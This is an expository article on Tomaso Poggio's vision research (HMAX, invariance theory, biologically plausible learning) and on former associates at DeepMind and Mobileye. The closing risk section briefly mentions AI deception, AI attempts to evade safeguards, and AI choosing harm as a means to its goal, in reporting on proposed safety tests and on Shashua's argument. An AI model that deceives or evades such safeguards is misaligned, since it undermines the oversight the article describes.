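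People were right about 80% of the time and the model 82%. The team had not adjusted the model to fit the human data. The model also tended to make the same mistakes as people. For each photograph, the team compared the share of people who reported an animal with the share of the model's runs that did. The correlation was 0.84 for animals that filled the picture, 0.71 for heads and for animals at middle distance, and 0.60 for distant animals. Some of this agreement arises because both were right most of the time and the comparison includes photographs with and without animals. In a second experiment, people and the model did about equally well on photographs turned sideways or upside down, although the team had trained the model only on upright ones.

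The equal scores depended on when the mask appeared. When it came more than 80 milliseconds after the photograph appeared, or not at all, people did better than the model. The model also did much worse as clutter increased. An extension that directed a "spotlight of attention" at the animal improved the model's results on distant animals. Serre and colleagues presented HMAX as a model of the first moments of seeing, before eye movements and feedback contribute. Poggio later guessed that two-thirds of the circuitry in the visual cortex does something else.

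Wolf's report on HMAX, rather than the animal test, led Poggio to merge his two subgroups. Poggio saw the model's success as a new paradigm, in which a model of the brain is "more powerful than one based on engineering principles". The group later adapted HMAX to moving images. One system analysed video of caged mice and recorded when they ate, groomed or explored, about as accurately as human observers.

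### HMAX and deep learning

The engineering lead did not last. HMAX resembles the convolutional networks behind the later boom in computer vision, because both alternate pattern detection with pooling over positions, but those networks did not develop from it. Kunihiko Fukushima had described the Neocognitron, a network with alternating S and C layers, in 1980. Poggio writes that he and Riesenhuber did not know about this similar system at the time, though he considers theirs more faithful to physiology. Yann LeCun and colleagues had published their convolutional network for reading documents in 1998, and Serre and colleagues cite it among the systems on which they built their brain model.

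HMAX and convolutional networks differ mainly in how their layers learn. A convolutional network adjusts every layer to reduce errors on labelled pictures, whereas most of HMAX either has fixed settings or stores image fragments regardless of the task. Once researchers had a million labelled photographs and fast enough hardware, training every layer worked much better. AlexNet, a convolutional network, won the main image-recognition competition in 2012.

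Serre, by then at Brown University, compared people with a deep network called VGG16 on a similar animal task in *How Deep is the Feature Analysis underlying Rapid Visual Categorization?* (Eberhardt, Cader and Serre, 2016). People tested online had half a second to answer and scored 77.4%. VGG16 scored 95%, and 97% after extra training on the task. The network's middle layers predicted people's choices better than its top layers did. Agreement peaked after about ten layers of processing, close to the number of stages that Serre and Poggio's group had estimated for the ventral stream. This supports HMAX's rough depth but not its particular operations, which the study did not test.

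Vision scientists have credited HMAX mainly as an account of fast human vision. Eberhardt and colleagues note that it fits people's quick decisions well, but add that newer networks explain brain recordings better, despite being built without constraints from neuroscience. In *Animal Detection Precedes Access to Scene Category* (2012), HMAX performed best of four models of fast vision on a set of object and scene categories. But it classified scenes better than objects, while people showed the opposite pattern.

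### The theory of invariance

By 2010 Poggio was embarrassed that nobody could explain why models like HMAX worked. Smale had tried to describe them mathematically, but his attempt produced "a clean mathematical formulation but little more". In March 2011 Poggio stopped concentrating on which features the layers detect and proposed that the main purpose of the ventral stream is to cancel out changes such as shifts, scaling and rotation. He called this idea the "magic theory".

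Poggio's student Joel Leibo tested how much a standard viewpoint would help. A simple classifier trained on one picture of a dog and one of a cat did no better than chance, 50%, on new ones. When the pictures came from one standard viewpoint, a single example of each was enough for quite good results. Poggio wrote the first long report alone, then brought in Leibo, Jim Mutch, Fabio Anselmi, Rosasco and Andrea Tacchetti. Leibo and Tacchetti later worked in industry.

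The central step is to compare a new image with every shifted version of a stored template, rather than undo the shift in the image. For example, on a ring of three pixels, the image might be (2, 1, 0) and the template (1, 0, 3). Multiplying them pixel by pixel and adding the products gives 2. The two shifted templates, (3, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 1), give 7 and 3. If the image shifts to (0, 2, 1), the three results become 3, 2 and 7, the same numbers in a different order. In both cases the maximum is 7 and the sum is 12. Any summary that ignores order is therefore invariant to shifts, and a C unit in HMAX computes one such summary. The template need not resemble the image, so a young animal could store the shifted versions by watching any object move and use them for objects it has never seen.

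This argument is exact for shifts but fails for objects that turn in depth, because turning brings hidden parts into view. Faces change in similar ways as they turn, though, so stored views of some faces can help in recognizing a new face, but not a car. Poggio, Leibo and Mutch used this to explain why the brain has separate areas for faces. The theory gives HMAX's alternating layers a purpose, but it covers only variation caused by viewing conditions. A recognizer must also identify both a terrier and a greyhound as dogs, which deep networks learned to do from labelled examples. From 2016, Poggio used compositional sparsity instead to explain why having many layers helps.

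### Matching a model to the brain

HMAX's supporters had argued for the model on the grounds that it responded like neurons and made mistakes like people. Poggio later questioned how much such similarities can establish. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) compared a range of networks with recordings from monkeys. Networks with very different designs scored almost the same, except in the first visual area, where networks built to imitate that area did better.

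Han and colleagues tested whether the scoring method was at fault by replacing the brain with a network whose design they knew. They asked which of six candidates best predicted its responses. One candidate always had the correct design, though usually with different starting weights. There was no noise, and they sampled 3,000 units per layer, far more than neuroscientists can usually record.

The standard method, linear regression, usually identified the right design. But for some layers of ResNet18, which processes images in a single forward pass, the best match was CORnet-S, a network with recurrent connections. A neuroscientist who got the same result from a brain would have wrongly concluded that it used recurrence. A second method, which compares how two systems represent sets of images, identified the correct design each time, sometimes by a small margin. Telling broad families of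 networks apart was harder. When the team compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers, which use a different operation called attention, many layers of the target networks showed no significant difference between the two families.

More natural test images and recordings from more units helped. But AlexNet already predicted the monkey brain about as well as it predicted a copy of itself with different starting weights, so higher scores may not distinguish designs much further. Han and colleagues recommend checking anatomy separately and designing images for which rival models make different predictions. By this standard, the recordings from cats are better evidence for HMAX's maximum operation than the model's score on animal photographs.

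### Learning without exact backpropagation

Anatomy is also the main objection to the idea that the brain learns by backpropagation, the method that trains deep networks. If two connections in a row have strengths w₁ and w₂, an input x produces the output w₂w₁x. When the output is wrong by e, backpropagation changes w₁ in proportion to e·w₂·x, so the change to the first connection depends on the strength of the second. A computer can look up w₂, but a brain would need a separate feedback connection of exactly that strength, and one for every forward connection.

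Qianli Liao worked on this problem as Poggio's student. The two published a paper with Leibo in 2016 on how much the symmetry between forward and feedback connections matters, and another in 2019 on scaling up biologically plausible rules, according to the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines' *Tomaso Poggio* page. Others had found ways to relax the symmetry requirement. Feedback alignment uses fixed random feedback strengths. The Kolen–Pollack rule changes the forward and feedback connections by the same amount and lets both decay by the same fraction at each step, so any difference between them shrinks. With a decay of 1% per step, less than a hundredth of the difference remains after 500 steps.

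These methods still assume that each forward neuron has a matching feedback neuron. Liao, Ziyin and colleagues (2024), in *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning*, asked how such a circuit could form. Michalowski (2026), in *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery*, MIT's news report on the study, quotes Liao's reason for asking: "The brain has to organize itself." *PNAS* published the study in October 2026. Its other authors include Poggio and Mark Harnett, an MIT neuroscientist in whose laboratory Liao is now also a postdoc.

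Their circuit has a forward stream that carries the image up and a feedback stream that carries the error down. The connections between the streams start out random, and the streams can differ in size. Signals that cross between the streams only guide learning and do not make neurons fire. Each connection changes in proportion to the product of the signal at its sending end and the teaching signal at its receiving end, minus some decay.

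If the cross-connections in both directions learn at the same rate, they come to mirror each other, for the same reason as in the Kolen–Pollack rule. Liao and colleagues prove that if the forward and feedback routes also line up, then, apart from decay, the forward weights change by H times the change that backpropagation would make, where H is a matrix determined by the cross-connections. For any gradient g, the product gᵀHg is never negative, so learning never goes directly against the gradient. But they do not prove that the two routes will line up. The routes lined up on most layers in most successful runs, but training diverged in an example with four hidden layers.

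The team compared the circuit with standard training and three alternatives on seven sets of images. These are four of the results, in per cent correct:

| Data set | Backpropagation | Feedback alignment | Weight mirroring | Kolen–Pollack | Self-assembling circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 50.36 | 47.85 | 49.35 | 48.16 | 51.91 |
| SVHN | 78.20 | 78.03 | 78.08 | 78.20 | 78.50 |
| STL10 | 41.00 | 39.29 | 39.48 | 40.32 | 41.50 |
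| ChestMNIST | 73.26 | 70.44 | 70.14 | 71.03 | 73.21 |

The circuit beat backpropagation on six of the seven datasets, though never by more than 1.6 points. All these networks were small and fully connected. The small convolutional networks in the random-label experiment did far better on CIFAR10, so a score of 52% is little evidence of whether the rule would work in the kind of network that recognizes images well. The team also tested which connections needed to learn. When only the forward connections could learn, accuracy on CIFAR10 was about 40%, no better than a linear model. It rose to about 46% when the connections from the feedback stream to the forward stream could also learn, and matching backpropagation required learning in all four sets of connections.

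Performance was best when the feedback stream had five to eight times as many connections as the forward stream. Feedback also greatly outnumbers forward input in parts of the visual system. The clearest prediction is that all four kinds of connection should be plastic. Experimenters can check this directly, and it is the sort of anatomical test that Han and colleagues had asked for.

In the accompanying commentary, *The Self-Assembling Brain*, Dongsung Huh (2026) sees several obstacles. The feedback stream does not register which forward neurons were silent, which could matter in harder tasks, and small routing errors build up over many layers. The circuit also finishes processing a still image before it learns from it, whereas the cortex receives continuous input. Nobody has yet directly shown that the cortex has connections that carry teaching signals without contributing to ordinary firing.

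### From the Intelligence Initiative to CBMM

Much of this later work took place in the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), which grew out of the Intelligence Initiative that Poggio and the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum started at MIT. They argued that no one had seriously tried to understand intelligence as a whole since the beginning of artificial intelligence fifty years earlier, and that computing and neuroscience had since advanced enough to try again. Mriganka Sur and Marc Kastner, two senior MIT scientists, pressed them to act on the idea. A workshop at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences drew unexpected enthusiasm from the faculty, and a second one formed part of MIT's 150th anniversary in 2011. MIT then gave seed money to projects across the university.

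In 2013 the US National Science Foundation made the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM) one of its Science and Technology Centers, with $25 million for the first five years. Poggio became a director. He hoped to develop machines with enough humanlike intelligence to pass a "full" Turing test, and he thought this would require a new cycle of basic research. He expected commercial machine learning to produce useful assistants in the meantime, but not machines of this kind.

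CBMM also extended Poggio's teaching beyond his own group through its summer course at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, where students from other universities spend about three weeks on lectures and projects about brains and machines. The centre's page on Poggio lists Han, Liao and Tacchetti among his present and past advisees. The science foundation supports such centres for at most ten years, and CBMM has outlasted that period. Poggio and several colleagues still gave it as an affiliation on their *PNAS* paper of October 2026.

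## Former members of the group in AI companies and their views on AI

Biographies tend to group together Poggio's best-known links to the AI industry. The Lex Fridman Podcast, for example, introduces him as an advisor to Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Amnon Shashua of Mobileye and Christof Koch of the Allen Institute. "Advisor" is accurate for Koch, whose thesis Poggio effectively directed, though not officially. It is less accurate for Shashua, who came to Poggio mainly as a postdoc, and for Hassabis, who spent part of a one-year fellowship at MIT.

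### Shashua and Mobileye

Shashua did his doctorate at MIT under Shimon Ullman, a colleague of Poggio's in the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and then became a postdoc at Poggio's centre. He studied the geometry of vision, which relates the positions of points in different photographs of the same object. For instance, given two photographs and a few matching points in a third, one can calculate where the remaining points will appear there. The calculation follows from how cameras form images, so it needs no training examples.

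The group's work on detecting objects was a separate project that relied on examples. Poggio had bought rubber dinosaurs and other toys as possible test objects but found no interesting use for them. As a consultant to Daimler-Benz, he learned from its technical managers that a car guided by cameras would have to recognize other cars and pedestrians, and he chose pedestrians as the test objects.

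Poggio thought the templates Sinha suggested looked like Haar wavelets, which measure the difference in average brightness between neighbouring rectangles. If the left half of a patch has an average brightness of 180 and the right half 60, the difference is 120, which suggests a vertical edge. An evenly lit patch gives zero. If one ignores the sign of the difference, a dark coat against a pale wall gives the same value as a pale coat against a dark wall, so the measure captures a person's outline better than the raw pixels do.

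Constantine Papageorgiou trained a classifier on such descriptions of pedestrians. He then spent a month in Germany writing a faster, coarser version, which ran on a PC in the trunk of an experimental Mercedes. Another student, Anuj Mohan, made the system better at finding partly hidden people by arranging several support vector machines in a hierarchy.

Shashua co-founded Mobileye in Israel in 1999. Its camera systems detect pedestrians, as Papageorgiou's car did, but Poggio writes that Shashua was not directly involved in the group's object detection, and calls it ironic that Mobileye became the "poster child" for commercial machine learning.

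Shashua's own subject was useful to Mobileye too. In 2003 he and his colleagues Gideon Stein and Ofer Mano described how to judge distance with a single camera. Suppose the camera is at height H above a flat road, and the point where the car ahead touches the road appears y pixels below the horizon. If f is the camera's focal length in pixels, the distance is

Z = fH / y

With f = 800 and H = 1.25 metres, a car 20 pixels below the horizon is 50 metres away, and one 40 pixels below it is 25 metres away. Measuring y one pixel too small adds 2.6 metres to the first distance but only 0.6 metres to the second.

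The McGovern Institute describes Poggio as a former director of Mobileye. In 2014 he was very proud of the company and bet that the driverless car would come from Mobileye rather than Google. He was wrong about Google, whose sister company Waymo opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in 2020.

Mobileye did much better than some of Poggio's other ventures. He consulted for the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines for almost a decade, until it filed for bankruptcy protection in 1994. He also helped start nFX, which used his group's learning methods to generate new drawings in an artist's style from a few originals. He said the technology was good but too early. The investment firm Harris & Harris lost a couple million dollars on nFX, even though Adobe eventually bought the company. The McGovern Institute also lists OrCam, DigitalPersona, Imagen, Arris Pharmaceutical and DeepMind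 among the companies he was "involved in starting, or investing in".

### Hassabis's year between three universities

Hassabis designed video games and ran his own studio before he turned to neuroscience. According to Academia Europaea's *Demis Hassabis*, he did his doctorate at University College London (UCL) between 2005 and 2009 under Eleanor Maguire, studying how the brain supports memory and imagination. His best-known result was that people with damage to the hippocampus, a structure needed for forming memories, also have trouble imagining new scenes. In 2009 and 2010 he held a Sir Henry Wellcome Fellowship jointly at UCL's Gatsby Unit, which specializes in theoretical neuroscience and machine learning; Harvard's psychology department; and MIT's McGovern Institute, where Poggio works.

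Calling Hassabis "Poggio's postdoc" therefore describes only one part of a short, shared appointment. When he lectured at MIT in 2019, the biography published by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences mentioned "postdocs at MIT and Harvard" without naming a supervisor. Poggio was one of the two contacts for that lecture, and his research centre co-hosted it, so he and Hassabis had evidently stayed in touch.

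Neither Poggio nor Hassabis says much about the year in his longer accounts of his career. Poggio's 2014 chapter doesn't mention Hassabis or DeepMind, although it names much less prominent members of the group and lists, for fun, 31 Nobel laureates he had met. (Hassabis won a Nobel Prize in 2024.) Poggio wrote most of the chapter before Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, so he may not have expected readers to look for Hassabis's name. In a long conversation at Stanford (McDowell, 2026), Hassabis traced his path through chess, games, neuroscience and DeepMind but didn't mention MIT.

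Poggio invested in DeepMind, which was founded by Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Hassabis recalled at Stanford that the company's business plan, to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, confused British venture capitalists. The company began with a couple of million dollars, and its founders took no salary. Money from someone who took the plan seriously would have mattered at that point, but Poggio's investment is poor evidence that he shaped the research.

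### Where DeepMind's ideas came from

The company's first major success was a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. It combined a deep network, which found patterns in the picture, with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The network estimates Q(s, a), the future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move, training pushes this estimate towards

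r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum is over the next possible actions a′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If a point is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, the winning move has a value of 1, the move before it 0.9, and the move ten steps earlier 0.35. In this way credit for a point spreads back to the moves that led to it.

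Until the program wins a point, it has no reward to credit to its earlier moves. Hassabis remembered that for months it lost every game of Pong, the simplest game in the set, 21–0. He began to wonder whether DeepMind was ten or twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, perhaps by luck, and soon it was winning whole games.

Poggio's theory of learning does not readily cover this case, because his stability theorem assumes independent examples from one fixed distribution. Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, and the network's own moves determine what it sees next. DeepMind reduced the problem with "experience replay", which stores past moments and trains the network on a random sample of them. DeepMind compared this to the way the hippocampus replays recent experience during rest, a subject much closer to Hassabis's doctoral field than to Poggio's work on vision.

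In a 2017 review, *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis and three colleagues described how brain research had influenced the company's work. They traced reinforcement learning partly to research on animal conditioning, and discussed attention, several kinds of memory, and planning. The review cites Riesenhuber and Poggio's 1999 paper on HMAX as one of several works behind layered networks for vision, and credits Fukushima with the earlier idea.

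Poggio had also been sceptical of neural networks, the technology DeepMind relied on. In the late 1980s he told Geoffrey Hinton, one of their leading advocates, that the term was just a sexy name for statistics. He later said he had been mostly right but had completely missed how a good metaphor can attract good people to a field.

The case for Poggio's influence is stronger for the general programme of studying brains and building intelligent machines together. He and Hassabis had similar ambitions. As a boy, Poggio wanted to build intelligent machines that could solve the scientific problems that excited him, such as time travel, and Hassabis describes AI as the ultimate tool for science. But Hassabis dates his ambition to his teens and says he studied neuroscience partly to find ideas for algorithms. He had the plan before he reached MIT, so Poggio could encourage it and help fund it but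 cannot have been its source.

DeepMind's work has since moved further from the brain. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used a network to narrow an enormous search to promising moves. AlphaFold used a similar idea to predict the shapes of proteins, and learned from about 150,000 known structures. Hassabis called the effectiveness of transformers, the networks behind language models, probably the only scientific surprise of the past 15 years. He had not expected a system to learn language so well from the internet without acting in the world. One of his explanations is that people who rate a model's answers pass on some of their own experience of the world. Developers could then improve these systems by making them larger, which took engineering and money but little neuroscience.

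### Leibo and Tacchetti

Joel Leibo and Andrea Tacchetti, who both trained with Poggio, also joined DeepMind. They had worked on his theory of invariance, but at DeepMind they turned to the behaviour of groups, which he had hardly studied.

Leibo helped to develop Concordia, software for simulating societies with language models. Each simulated person describes an attempted action in ordinary language, and another model, the "game master", determines what happens. Characters typically choose an action by answering three questions: what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in that situation. Researchers can use the simulations to study how norms form or whether agents cooperate, though it is uncertain how far the results apply to real people.

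Tacchetti has used machine learning to design economic rules. He worked on a 2022 experiment in which people with unequal amounts of money could pay into a shared fund, which grew before the players received it back. A program learned to divide the fund in a way that players would vote for. Its rule partly corrected the initial inequality and penalized people who contributed little, and it won a majority against the alternatives. In 2025 Tacchetti and colleagues presented this method more generally as "deep mechanism design". Players' votes are a limited measure of fairness, since a majority can choose a rule that treats a minority badly.

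### Whether machines could be conscious

Koch and Hassabis both think a machine could be highly intelligent without being conscious, but for different reasons. Koch favours integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. According to this theory, a system's consciousness depends on how strongly its physical parts affect one another as a whole, not on what it computes. In a 2024 paper, Koch, Tononi and five colleagues analysed a simple computer that exactly imitates another system. Although the two behave identically, they have different degrees of consciousness under the theory, because the computer's circuits break up into small, weakly connected pieces. Koch compares this to simulating a black hole, which does not bend space around the computer.

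On this view, no improvement in software could make an ordinary digital computer conscious, but hardware built more like a brain might be. The argument depends on the theory, which is highly contested. More than 100 researchers signed an open letter in 2023 calling the theory pseudoscience, and a large experiment that Koch and others published in 2025 contradicted predictions of both this theory and its main rival.

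Hassabis puts more weight on computation. He told his Stanford audience that human minds are approximately Turing machines, meaning general-purpose computers. He believes that current AI systems are not conscious, but he considers the question poorly defined and acknowledges that others disagree. He advises building AI as a tool first, using it to help define consciousness rigorously, and only then letting society decide whether to create machines that seem conscious. The order matters to him because he regards consciousness as a design choice. If it could instead arise by accident in a sufficiently capable system, developers might create a conscious machine before they had the definition.

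In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo and three colleagues, including Stanley Bileschi, another former member of Poggio's group, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, without waiting for a definition. An AI agent might be able to sign contracts and face penalties for breaking them without having any right to vote or to continue existing. Courts already do something similar when they seize a ship for debts because its owner is out of reach. This approach could settle who is accountable, which is a pressing problem whether or not machines feel anything, but it leaves open whether a machine can suffer. A society that grants rights only when they are useful could easily neglect a machine that does.

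Poggio's starting point differs from all of these. He wrote in 2014 that he studies the brain because it generates "what philosophers call the mind and what we call intelligence". He hoped machines would pass the Turing test, which measures only behaviour. Koch's argument implies that a machine could pass it without experiencing anything.

### Risk and alignment

Of the former associates, Hassabis has made the most detailed proposals on risk. At Stanford he predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with all the cognitive abilities of the brain, would arrive around 2030. He said he would have preferred to develop it slowly in a research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if that had taken ten years longer. Instead, companies and countries are racing to build it, which he compares to a prisoner's dilemma. Each laboratory would be safer if all of them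 took more time, but one that slows down alone loses ground to the others.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a US standards body to change these incentives. Laboratories would at first volunteer their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before entering the US market. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats, deception and attempts to evade safeguards. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if necessary. Small companies and universities whose models fell below the threshold would be exempt.

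A rule that binds every leading laboratory addresses the dilemma. But the body's independence would be in doubt, because industry would provide most of its money and the laboratories would help write the first tests. Hassabis wants the body to develop its own secret tests later.

He wrote this as DeepMind's chief executive. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that he left that post in August 2026 to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. He still leads the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). In a message quoted in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026), he again called AGI "close at hand" and stressed the need to get the next steps right. But Koray Kavukcuoglu now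 runs daily operations and oversees the Gemini models, so Hassabis has less direct control over how cautiously the company releases them.

Shashua has approached safety as an engineer with a specific machine to certify. In 2017 he and two Mobileye colleagues proposed a set of formal rules for self-driving cars. One gives the minimum safe distance behind another car:

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2c)

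Here v is the speed of the rear car and u is the speed of the front car. The rule assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at rate c, while the rear car accelerates at rate a throughout its response time ρ and then brakes at a gentler rate b. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and c = 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is about 40 metres. Doubling the response time raises it to 56.5 metres.

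A car that keeps this distance cannot hit the one in front as long as the assumptions hold. The guarantee doesn't cover cases where the camera fails to see the other car, and it depends on being able to define a collision. Many of the harms that worry Hassabis have no such definition. On alignment, Shashua and the same two colleagues argued in 2020 that one must distinguish harm a system causes blindly from harm it chooses as a means to its goal. They concluded that most machine learning then in use did not pose a danger of the second kind of harm, but warned that careless design could create it.

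Leibo doubts that there is a single set of values with which to align AI. In a 2025 paper, he and his colleagues at Google DeepMind rejected the assumption that rational people would agree on one ethics if they talked for long enough. They want AI systems to follow the norms of each setting and community, with many overlapping authorities instead of one. Hassabis, by contrast, hopes that a US body will lead to shared international standards. The two positions are compatible on dangers that almost everyone wants to prevent, such as engineered pandemics, but they conflict when a community's norms permit something that outsiders consider harmful. Leibo's approach then needs some authority to decide whether to allow it.

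Poggio encountered an early version of these concerns in his own laboratory. Around 2002 his doctoral student Tony Ezzat built a system that could produce video of a real person saying things she had never said, and viewers could not tell it from genuine footage. The *Boston Globe*'s front-page story focused on the ethics. Poggio was "a bit irritated" that it had not focused on the technology, though he later saw the article as great publicity. Hassabis now says his proposed standards body should check for practices such as adding digital watermarks to AI-generated images.
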